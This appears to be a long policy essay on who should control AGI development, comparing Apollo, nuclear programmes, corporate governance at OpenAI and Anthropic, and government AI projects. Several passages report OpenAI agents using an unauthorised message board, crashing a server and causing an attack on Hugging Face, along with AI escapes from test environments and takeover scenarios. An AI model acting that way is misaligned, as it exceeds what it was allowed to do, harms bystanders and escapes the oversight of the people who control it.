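Kennedy's goal was to land a man on the Moon and return him safely to Earth before the decade ended, and anyone with a television could tell whether NASA had done it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Science of Moonshots*, based on a 2026 event about ambitious research programmes, concludes that a successful moonshot needs a goal that anyone can define and a clear path to it. It gives Apollo, the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project as examples. Several people at the event complained that "moonshot" had become a marketing term for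 ambitious science in general.

AGI development doesn't have a goal of this kind. Developers define AGI in different ways, and a company may prefer whichever definition suits its investors or contracts. If Congress passed a law that applied to "AGI", a company could avoid it by arguing that its system did not qualify. The path to AGI is also uncertain, which is why Chessen and Martell want to fund alternatives to the designs that companies favour.

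The landing also gave Congress an obvious time to stop. Members could refuse to buy more than fifteen Saturn V rockets because those were enough to reach the Moon. But a company that achieved AGI would have a very valuable product and a strong reason to build a better one. The four large companies have already told investors to expect higher spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks their combined total will probably reach a trillion dollars unless the industry deliberately slows down.

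The United States had only one programme in its race with the Soviet Union to the Moon, so cancelling Apollo would have ended the American effort. Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, describes two races in AI, one among about five American companies and the other between the United States and China. If a government stopped one of those companies, the others could hire its researchers and take over its customers. A US rule would have to apply to every American lab to have much effect, and it still would not bind developers in China.

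### Openness, danger and expertise

AI development is more open than Apollo in that anyone can try a released model and publish its faults, whereas nobody outside the programme could try out an Apollo spacecraft. But it is also more secret in some ways, because a lab can keep its training methods, internal test results and unreleased models to itself. Labs have commercial reasons for this and sometimes a good security reason, since a thief could use a stolen model without the lab's safeguards. Chessen and Martell want openness and also want to protect models as national assets, but they do not explain what they would publish and what they would keep secret.

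A legislature that supervises AI labs may need a committee that can see secret material, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could, and public hearings for everything else.

Apollo is a poor guide to governing the dangers of AI. Its gravest physical risks fell on astronauts who had volunteered, and taxpayers risked mainly their money, which their elected representatives in Congress voted to spend. AI can harm people who never agreed to take part and had no representative to agree for them.

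In its risk to bystanders, AGI looks more like genetic research in Cambridge than like Apollo. Hugging Face, for example, was a bystander to the OpenAI test that led to the attack on it in July 2026. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, reports that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board while attempting a task that its designers thought impossible.

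The government also understood Apollo well enough to inspect its contractors' work and find faults they had missed. No comparable US agency designs frontier AI models, and the government depends on the labs for access and for much of the knowledge needed to judge their work. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order asking some companies to let the government review powerful models 30 days before release. Compliance is voluntary, and the 30 days are useful only to reviewers who know what to look for. The government could hire more specialists, but it would have to compete with the labs' salaries.

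### What can replace the power of the purse?

Even when a government pays for none of the work, it controls things that AI companies need or want, including legal permission, land, electricity, chips, public contracts and protection from lawsuits.

A licensing law would forbid companies to train or release certain models without permission. This is the closest substitute for Congress's annual vote on Apollo's funding, because work would stop unless the regulator approved it. Private nuclear reactors have needed licences since 1954. The regulator would need a measurable trigger, such as the amount of compute used in training, because the definition of AGI is disputed. A licence could set safety requirements and conditions for stopping work, but it would not normally govern how much a company invests or how it shares its profits.

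**Power and land permits.** Data centres need a lot of land and electricity, so local and state authorities can delay or block them. Supply problems do affect spending. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. But planning boards usually consider matters such as noise and grid load, and have no say over what companies train in the data centres. A company refused in one place can also try another. Chessen and Martell want the government to expand the electricity supply. They don't suggest it, but the government could require labs to accept inspections in return for that power.

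Governments can restrict exports of the advanced chips that AI requires. The United States has done so mainly against China. Chessen and Martell think these rules give America a clear advantage in computing power, but note that China can respond by using older chips in larger numbers and making its models more efficient. Export rules have much less effect on a lab that buys its chips at home. The restrictions the US government reportedly imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 suggest that officials can apply similar powers to a finished model. They can act quickly, without a vote in Congress, which makes the power useful in an emergency but harder for the public to supervise.

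A government can use procurement to influence AI companies by refusing to buy from those that do not meet its terms. NASA had this power over its contractors, but it is weaker when a company has plenty of private customers. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract because it would not give up limits on the use of its models for surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Gibbons reports that the Defense Department then designated the company a "supply chain risk", and that the courts found this unlawful. Because the government was trying to remove a company's restrictions, the dispute shows that public purchasing power can make AI less cautious as well as more cautious, depending on who is in office.

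Liability law lets courts make a company pay for harm it causes, which gives the company and its insurers a reason to prevent it. A legislature can strengthen that incentive by making some kinds of harm easier to prove. But lawsuits usually come after the damage, and no company can pay out more than it is worth. Ferguson's editors report that Anthropic's planned share sale could value it at nearly $1 trillion. That would cover most accidents, but not the catastrophes that the labs have warned about.

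The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require American companies to put government orders for national defence ahead of other customers. A president could use it to obtain chips or computing time for a public project. The Act comes closest to direct command over private industry, but Congress designed it to get things made, so it is poorly suited to stopping work. It would also give control to the president, and Congress would have little say in each decision.

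Together, these powers could give a government considerable influence over safety and some ability to stop a model, but much less control over what the companies choose to build. They would also fall to many officials, including regulators, judges, mayors and the president, whereas the Apollo budget gave members of Congress one regular occasion to argue about the whole project.

### Are nuclear weapons a better comparison?

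American officials often prefer to compare AI with the atomic bomb. Gibbons quotes Chris Wright, the energy secretary, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The Common Dreams opinion article *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* notes that the order setting up the Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme, compares the mission's urgency and ambition with the Manhattan Project's.

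Gibbons thinks such comparisons are misleading policymakers, but she finds one useful. An American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and the head of a frontier lab can decide to release a model that might eventually help people do great harm. In both cases a single person has enormous responsibility. However, voters elect the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas the chief executive of an AI company has no democratic mandate and answers to investors.

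These restraints on a president are weaker than they look, since nobody could complete an impeachment in the half-hour a missile takes to arrive. Gibbons accepts that there are real questions about how well they work. But her argument about legitimacy still holds, because the public chose the president and can choose a different one at the next election.

Gibbons's second comparison is about "surety", the Defense Department's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Armies guard warheads and try to prevent anyone from using them without permission, whereas AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. She concludes that surety is much harder for AI, and recommends stricter test environments, delays to the release of more capable models, and strict limits on recursive self-improvement. She also wants any oversight to apply to every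 developer.

Other critics point to practical differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian-language account of an essay in Foreign Affairs, notes that inspectors can track nuclear material far more easily than the components of AI, and that states built the bomb and still control it. It adds that the bombing of Hiroshima made the danger of nuclear weapons plain to everyone, whereas the recent escapes of AI systems from test environments remain remote from most people's lives and have not yet caused large-scale damage. Politicians who want strict rules for AI therefore have to win support for them before a disaster. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* warns that treating AI like a nuclear attack encourages all-or-nothing thinking, which made the original arms race more dangerous.

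Tooze objects more generally to historical comparisons. He thinks people choose ones with a comforting end, such as an arms race that the world survived, and so underestimate how new their situation is. His objection applies to Apollo at least as well as to the bomb, since Apollo turned out well.

Civil nuclear power after 1954 resembles private AGI more closely than either Apollo or the Manhattan Project does. Private companies owned the reactors and hoped to profit from them, people living nearby bore some of the risk, and a public agency decided whether the reactors could operate. The comparison is limited because an AI model, unlike a reactor, can be copied by anyone who obtains its files. It is still useful for examining what the state can demand of a private owner.

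### What transfers and what needs a substitute

Congress could do much of what it did well during Apollo without paying for the project. Committees can question the heads of private labs in public every year, demand documents and investigate accidents. The government could also inspect labs as NASA inspected its contractors, if it had enough people with the right knowledge. Mondale learnt of the Phillips report only by luck, so a law could require labs to report their own serious safety reviews without being asked.

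The annual veto needs a substitute, most plausibly a licence for the largest training runs that expires after a fixed period. A lab would then have to justify its work again to keep going, much as NASA did. Congress would need to write the expiry date into the law, because a permanent licence would leave the lab free to continue until somebody objects, as it is now.

Sharing the benefits would also require a different method. Congress could send Apollo's money to particular towns, but private labs choose where to build and their owners keep the profits. Taxes could redistribute some of those profits. Another possible model is the communications satellite company that Congress created in 1962, which had public shareholders and presidential appointees.

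Governments have no good substitute for choosing the aim of AGI development themselves. A regulator can reject a dangerous system, but it cannot easily make a company want to build something else. Public money could support the research that companies neglect, as Chessen and Martell propose, which might produce safer or more useful kinds of AI, but OpenAI would still be free to make an automated AI researcher its first priority.

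## Should the companies decide, and can they hold themselves to account?

Companies have a good claim to build AGI, because they move quickly, compete with one another and are harder for a government to use against its critics. They have a much weaker claim to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given the power to choose directors to a body with a public mission. But the public does not choose those bodies' members, and neither body in its present form has yet won an open dispute with its company's managers.

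### The case for private development

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, argues for private development in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes both nationalisation and smaller government stakes in AI companies, and prefers broad taxes and rules that apply generally.

Thierer first argues that nobody knows in advance which technical approach or business will succeed. Competing firms try different ones, and customers and investors abandon the failures. A government that owned AI companies would have to choose between them itself. Thierer points out that the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms a few years ago, so an official choosing which firms to back then could easily have missed them. He also thinks that this freedom to experiment gives the United States its lead over countries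 with more centralised economies.

Thierer also expects firms under political control to put their effort into pleasing officials. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance comes to identify the public interest with the interests of the existing companies. President Jimmy Carter later chose Kahn to deal with such problems at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. Kahn concluded that the only effective remedy was to abolish the board.

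His free speech argument is the most persuasive, because it applies even to a competent government. People increasingly use AI to find information, so officials who controlled the models could influence what people read and hear. Thierer describes how Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. If there are several independent labs, someone who distrusts one company's model can use another's.

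Thierer supports all this with the history of earlier information technologies. He argues that licensing and price controls protected monopolies in American broadcasting and telephones, whereas the internet flourished because people could start new services without permission. But public research and regulation also helped create the internet industry. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell* explains that the telephone monopoly had to give others access to its network on equal terms, which mattered more than anyone expected once government researchers began to link computers.

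Fewer companies also compete at the frontier than in most of the software industry. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Very few new companies could match that. Competition also gives each lab a reason not to delay a model for safety.

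Thierer makes a strong case against government ownership, but it has little bearing on who should set the limits on risk. People's purchases can show which chatbot they prefer, but bystanders are not buying anything, so the market cannot show whether they accept the chance of a catastrophe.

### Bostrom's plan to let the world buy in

OpenAI's leaders say that they do not want a few institutions to control AI either. Wealth Professional's *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* quotes an essay in which Altman and his colleague Jakub Pachocki rejected a future where a few institutions have "most of the capability and most of the upside". One way to avoid that future without a government takeover would be to let people all over the world own the companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this idea in detail. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment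 as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a model with five elements:

1. One or more companies develop AGI and encourage people and institutions in many countries to buy their shares.
2. Governments make it less likely that any state will expropriate the companies, for example by promising not to nationalise them or impose punitive taxes.
3. The companies strengthen their own governance, perhaps with boards that meet more often and have more resources for internal oversight.
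4. The companies work within a government's rules for responsible AI, or in partnership with that government.
5. Governments add international agreements where these are desirable and feasible.

Bostrom thinks the existing industry is already fairly close to his model. The model is therefore partly an argument against changes, such as nationalisation, that would move the industry away from it.

In the single-company version, which he calls OGI-1, an "AGI Corp" sells shares to the public and buys up its competitors. The government helps by waiving antitrust rules and restricting rivals' access to chips. This resembles the dominant developer that Altman called terrible, except that many more people would own it. The version with several companies, OGI-N, leaves out the mergers and the special help, and is closer to the present situation.

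Bostrom does not choose between the two versions, because the choice depends on what the main danger is. If AGI is an ordinary technology with many uses, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If superintelligence might escape human control, a single leader with no close rival could stop without being overtaken while its researchers worked on safeguards.

AGI Corp could separate shareholders' claims on profits from their voting power. Bostrom suggests, purely as an illustration, that anyone in the world might buy Class A shares with one vote each. Class B shares would have 10 votes and Class C shares 1,000, and the company could reserve both classes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Founders might also receive Class C shares. Investors from any single country could own at most perhaps 20 percent of the company, and charities with a mission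 to benefit humanity would ideally own a good part of it.

He expects wide ownership to bring political benefits as well as share out the money. A rival country that owned part of AGI Corp would have slightly less reason to race against it. Rich and politically influential shareholders would oppose any attempt to seize the company, because they would lose money. He also trusts property law more than a new institution, since courts and investors have relied on it for a long time.

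### How the model compares with public projects

Bostrom argues that a company with shareholders everywhere could represent the world better than an American government project. The United States has about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so a national project would leave everyone else without ownership or influence.

Bostrom compares a company with a national project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. For a national project, he generously assumes that all Americans would have equal stakes and everybody else none. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so the coefficient is 1 minus 0.042, or about 0.96. Both distributions are extremely unequal, but the company's is slightly less so. Governments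 in many countries would also tax the company's profits, which would spread the gains further.

A national project would also need a lot of public money and would give one government control of the technology. Bostrom thinks an international laboratory modelled on CERN would be fairer between countries, but slow to set up and hard to protect from spies, with staff from all over the world. He prefers Intelsat to CERN as a model. It was a satellite consortium whose member countries invested, voted roughly in proportion to their stakes and received a return. But private investors could not join it directly, and a similar body for AGI would need a treaty. He accepts that some countries might prefer such a body anyway, because an official partnership between governments would seem more legitimate than a foreign company.

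### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business, OpenAI Group. The business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The Foundation appoints and can remove those directors. It also owns a stake that Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued at about $130 billion at the time.

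The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) treats the safety rules as the most important. Directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests when deciding questions of safety or security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt the release of a model.

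The committee has used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information had held up other models. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that consider the restructuring a loss for the public, reports this testimony in an otherwise critical audit. The testimony is the best available evidence that a company's own structure can slow it down, although OpenAI has disclosed little about when or why the committee stepped in.

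The audit also found that the Foundation's directors are mostly supervising themselves. Everyone on the board of the business also sits on the Foundation's board, and Kolter is the only Foundation director who is not on both. OpenAI had agreed to name a second such director by late October 2026 but had not done so when the audit appeared in September. The auditors found no sign that the committee's part-time members had their own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told a court that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the business ensured safety.

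The events that led to the July attack on Hugging Face raise a more practical doubt. OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test on 27 June, but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The agents crashed a server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. The public does not know whether anyone told the committee. The committee's known interventions delayed releases, but this harm came from a model OpenAI had not yet released.

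An OpenAI board has openly confronted its chief executive only once so far, in November 2023, and pressure from Microsoft and the staff restored Altman. Under the new structure, the Foundation can replace directors who refuse to act, but it still cannot make employees stay or suppliers cooperate. A second attempt would probably be at least as hard, because investors and staff would have a great deal to lose in a company whose value Fortune (2026) put at $852 billion.

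Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle how far a court would enforce the company's founding purpose, because the judge and jury found that he had sued too late, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic*.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes how its founders and a trust share control of the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company and to be experts in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy.

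The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Other classes go to employees, with votes on a few matters, and to business partners, normally with no vote.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses most directors | The Foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses four of seven |
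| Who can remove those directors | The Foundation | The trust |
| What directors must consider on safety | The mission, ahead of shareholders' interests | A balance of shareholders, people affected and the public benefit |
| Public trading | Confidential filing in June 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust acts only through the directors it elects, so it would have to find directors willing to dismiss the chief executive. No public dispute has yet shown whether the trust would attempt this against the founders, or whether it would succeed.

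Anthropic's trust might well lose a dispute with the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator thezvi concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. If he is right about the votes, the trustees can supervise the founders only while the staff are willing to back the trustees. In 2023, OpenAI's staff backed the chief executive over the board.

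### What a small foreign shareholder could affect

Anthropic's share sale is a useful test of Bostrom's model because it let the public buy shares in a frontier lab directly. Suppose a teacher in Brazil bought ten shares at the offer price of $83. At that price the company's existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so there were roughly 13 billion of them.

Her financial stake is tiny. If Anthropic paid out $100 billion in dividends, she would receive about $75 before tax. The company does not expect to pay any dividend in the foreseeable future, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, so for now she can profit only by selling her shares for more than she paid.

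She has ten votes in the election of three directors but none on the four whom the trust chooses. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that all Class A shareholders together have 49.9 percent of the general votes, so the founders would win even if every other Class A shareholder voted with her. Each founder has one vote on how to use their joint share, so four of them can decide the outcome if a simple majority is enough.

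She also could not sue Anthropic for neglecting its public purpose. Delaware law allows such lawsuits only from shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of a public benefit corporation or, if it is listed, at least $2 million worth of its shares. At the offer price, she and any co-plaintiffs would need about 24,000 shares between them.

A Brazilian shareholder's stake in an AI company also wouldn't guarantee her the use of its products. The US restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026 covered all foreign nationals and its two most capable models, as Graylin and Rosenwasser describe. If the government issued a similar order now, she would lose access to a model made by her own company, and a shareholder vote could not restore it.

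A foreign government could do more. Bostrom lists six ways it could influence an AGI company: buying shares, regulating the product at home, suing, using diplomacy, appealing to international agreements or, as a last resort, seizing data centres on its territory. Most of these depend on its being a government, so it could use them without buying shares.

Anthropic's voting structure also changes how it compares with a government project on inequality. If investors worldwide owned its Class A shares in the same proportions as they own shares in general, the Gini coefficient for votes would rise from about 0.91 to between 0.95 and 0.96 once seven people held 50.1 percent of the votes. That is about the same as Bostrom's figure for an American government project. He says votes as well as profits should ideally be spread widely, but Anthropic has so far spread only the profits.

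### What selling shares changes

Anthropic's initial public offering was the largest in history, raising $81.3 billion. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20 percent of the shares on sale for individual investors. That is about 1.5 percent of the company, so founders, employees and large investors kept most of the ownership. Many more people may own small stakes through pension funds.

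Disclosure may be the most useful change for the public. Anyone can now read how Anthropic divides its votes and how much it has promised to spend. Investors can use this information to decide whether to provide more money, and journalists and legislators can use it to ask better questions.

Selling shares can help or harm safety. On the first day of trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to train and release its models, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he thought the sale had made this easier by strengthening the company's finances.

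The accounts support his claim over a year or so. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79.4 billion from the sale. Together, these are three times the $69.8 billion in commitments due within 12 months.

A longer halt would be much harder. Anthropic's total commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company can meet them only if revenue keeps growing quickly, as it has so far. A long delay to new models would put that growth at risk.

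The control held by Anthropic's seven founders protects them from shareholders who might demand faster releases, but it also prevents shareholders from removing founders who turn out to be reckless. Whether their control makes the company safer therefore depends largely on the founders' judgement.

OpenAI has also filed for a public share sale but has not set a date. It said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Its head of global affairs has told WIRED that the company will keep its structure after a sale. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm in writing that the Foundation will still appoint directors and that the safety committee will keep its rights.

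### Company boards and political power

The powers of directors and shareholders may matter much more if a company builds AGI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its publisher describes as work in progress, considers a project whose AGI reliably follows instructions. The project must decide who will give those instructions, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If the AGI then quickly became superintelligent, the project might be able to automate most of the economy, disarm other powers and prevent anyone else from catching up, which would make it a world government in practice.

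Forethought argues that corporate governance was not designed to control political power and has not been tested for it. A chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it once the AGI obeyed him. Even if the board kept control, power would belong to the largest shareholders, who are a small part of society. The scenario depends on very fast progress concentrated in one project, and Forethought calls it speculative.

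In 2023 Altman needed his staff's support to prevail over OpenAI's board. An AGI that could do the staff's work would remove that check on a chief executive. OpenAI's first priority is to build an automated AI researcher, and success would weaken the check.

But Forethought also considers a private company less likely than a government project to become a world government, because the government of the company's home country is far stronger at the start, can monitor the company and can take it over by force. Private development is therefore safer in this respect only if that government pays attention and is willing to act. Forethought expects the government to step in eventually, and fears that it would do so hastily.

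Some critics say that Bostrom's model leaves the companies alone. He replies that the government would regulate them or partner with them. He describes this as a kind of dual veto, because the company can decline to release a dangerous system and the government can forbid its release. In a national project, only the government would have a veto. If a company tried to seize power with its AGI, Bostrom would rely on the government having watched it closely, and he notes that officials in a government laboratory might try the same thing. He admits that his model has no particular answer to an AGI that tries to take over on its own initiative, but he sees this as a problem for every model.

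This is a fair reply to the charge of leaving companies alone, but it is hard to reconcile with his second element. Bostrom wants to make it as difficult and costly as possible for any government to expropriate AGI Corp. He suggests placing data centres in several countries, and possibly giving foreign governments the means to switch off American ones. Forethought thinks a private company is less dangerous mainly because its government could take it over. A state that gave up the power to seize a company could still regulate it, as Bostrom intends, but it would have fewer ways to stop the company if it defied the regulator.

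Bostrom also doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up with very fast progress. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or government representatives working inside the company. These additions would make his model look less like the existing industry, because the state would be much more closely involved.

Other critics object that the model would legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and early investors, some of whom may have made the world more dangerous. Bostrom answers that these people invested under the existing rules, so the presumption should be against confiscating their gains later. Governments could still tax the gains more heavily, for example with an extra 10 percent on incomes above $1 trillion.

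### Which decisions the companies can answer for

Companies can account best for their spending, because investors can compare the figures with earlier promises, although investors do this mainly with profit in mind.

On safety, OpenAI answers to its Foundation and, through the 20 concessions, to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Voters in those states elect their attorneys general, which gives the arrangement some democratic legitimacy, but people elsewhere have no vote. The arrangement is also hard for the public to monitor. WIRED reports that California's attorney general refused to release recent communications with the company. Anthropic's directors answer to trustees who are not publicly elected.

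Company structures can delay a single model, as OpenAI's committee has done, but they are less suited to making a company stop for good. OpenAI's charter still promises that the company will stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, but OpenAI has not explained how it would do this. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will not slow the frontier by itself and wants the whole industry to slow down together.

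Some of the gains will go to public causes. The Foundation, whose stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, planned to spend at least $1 billion in a year. Anthropic's filing assigns 5 percent of the company's shares to a public benefit fund, according to Kahawatungu. These are large gifts by philanthropic standards, but the people who run the funds choose who receives the money.

The public has the least influence over what the companies build. Companies can consult users about how a model should behave and still set their aims alone. thezvi reads Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's trustees could replace directors over that plan, but they could hardly tell the company to build something else, because its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. The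 OpenAI Foundation could therefore decide that OpenAI should not build AGI, but voters cannot require it to consider this.

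## Would a government project or public ownership give the public control?

A government project could take all five decisions away from the companies, but it would give most of them to the president, and Congress would have to fight for a say. Publicly owned computers and models would let elected governments decide how those systems are used, but wouldn't restrain private labs. Shares in the companies would bring in money for the public, but would give it control only if they carried enough votes or a veto.

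People often call all of these arrangements nationalisation, but the word strictly means transferring a private company or its key assets to state ownership. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* applies it to plans for the government to take shares in companies that private managers would still run. In Italy, the Five Star Movement has called for "state-run artificial intelligence". Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) points out that this confuses state ownership with national control, because private Italian firms could also keep the country's data under Italian control.

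### One project run by the government

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *The Project*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, describes how he expects this to happen. Washington decides that AGI is a military matter after something frightening happens, such as an AI helping novices make biological weapons or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs. The leading labs then merge more or less voluntarily and form a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. A few hundred researchers move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner doubts that the army would employ them directly, and compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

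He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks it is the least bad option. He thinks superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon in the world and, like a nuclear arsenal, should not be left to a chief executive. He doubts that any private company could keep its models from Chinese intelligence without the government's help. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow if the situation changed every week, and that someone would have to make quick decisions on poor evidence, as in a war.

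In Aschenbrenner's project, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity and act as a check on the executive. He notes that even the vice-president was not told about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials. He leaves the rest of the design for others to work out and complains that hardly anyone is doing so.

By December 2026, Aschenbrenner's forecast had come true only partly. The US government had temporarily restricted two of Anthropic's models and obtained voluntary promises from the largest labs. But the labs were still competitors, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public. The forecast's deadline has not passed, but a merger would now need the agreement of many more owners.

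In November 2024, a few months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to establish and fund a programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would choose the aim by law, which it never did for the atomic bomb. But the commission also wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts. That would suit companies planning data centres but weaken the annual vote that gave Congress most of its influence over Apollo.

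Neither proposal explains who inside the project could veto its decisions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) does, though it takes no position on whether the government should start such a project. It proposes a civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress to allow or forbid the training of larger models. The board would be modelled on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members are appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. The nuclear board can only advise the Energy Department, whereas the proposed board could give orders.

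The technical staff would have to present a safety case to the board at several points in the life of each model:

1. before the main training run begins
2. after that run, before the staff refine the model further
3. before anyone uses the model inside the project, for example to speed up research
4. before the model receives access to new systems, data or computing power

A supermajority of the board would have to agree each time. Between these checkpoints, any member of the technical staff who saw signs of imminent danger could halt a training run, just as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt. A special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, could audit the project.

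These rules are stricter than anything the labs have adopted, and a single project could follow them without worrying that a less careful American rival would overtake it. Under a similar rule, one worried OpenAI employee could have stopped the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

### Who could refuse the president?

The board would judge only whether a model was technically safe to train or use. The government would still decide what to use it for. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the danger of concentrated power outside the scope of her paper, but urges others to take it seriously.

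Aschenbrenner answers that Americans already live with this danger. Their army could seize power or kill most of them, and they rely for protection on elections, courts, laws and generals who would refuse an illegal order, not on private companies with rival arsenals. He argues that these institutions have lasted for centuries, while OpenAI's special board collapsed the first time anyone tested it.

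But the check Aschenbrenner describes depends on people, because a president who wants to break the law needs soldiers, officials and technicians to help him, and some of them may refuse. Aschenbrenner observes in a footnote that the head of a private lab could attempt a coup without the staff's cooperation, because AI would by then be doing most of their work. The same would be true of a president whose AI could do the work of officials and soldiers. His argument shows that an elected government has a better claim than a chief executive to command a superintelligence, but not that the old restraints would still work once the government had one.

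Congress would also find it hard to stop a project it no longer trusted. It could refuse the next year's money, but the model would already exist. Congress would have its best chance to set conditions at the start, when the president needed a law and a very large appropriation. It could then give a committee access to secret material, as it did with atomic energy in 1946, and require congressional consent before anyone used the model against people in the United States. It could also keep more than one developer going, though this would preserve some of the race that a single project is supposed to end.

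A president might be able to nationalise frontier AI development in practice, through a single government project, without Congress buying the labs. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that, read literally, the Defense Production Act would let a president direct so much computing power to such a project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that lawyers disagree about whether a president could do this without approval from Congress or the courts.

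### Public computers and models beside the companies

A government could instead build its own AI and leave the private labs in business. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders call this a public option. In their essay *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they explain that public institutions would run models that private ones had to match or beat to win customers. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) makes a similar proposal for the data centres that run AI, because a few firms own most of them.

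The best-known American precedent is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 to control floods and generate electricity in one of the country's poorest regions. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted its prices to serve as a yardstick for judging what private power companies charged. The companies objected that the comparison was unfair because the TVA had cheap public money and did not pay the taxes they paid. In 1939 the TVA and nearby towns bought out the main private company in Tennessee for about $78 million, which turned the public option into a monopoly in much of the region.

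The TVA's later history is less encouraging for those who want Congress in charge. In 1959 Congress let it borrow against its electricity income, and it gradually stopped needing appropriations for its power stations. It became more efficient to run, but Congress could also ignore it more easily. The president nominates its directors and the Senate confirms them, but in 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed enough of them to leave the board without a quorum for months. A public AI corporation that funded itself might be just as remote from voters and as vulnerable to a single president's decisions.

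Switzerland has built a small public option for AI. Researchers at public universities trained a language model called Apertus on a public supercomputer, using data they had a right to use. According to Schneier, Apertus cannot compete with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic on performance but is far more transparent. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that Spain and Singapore also run public AI labs.

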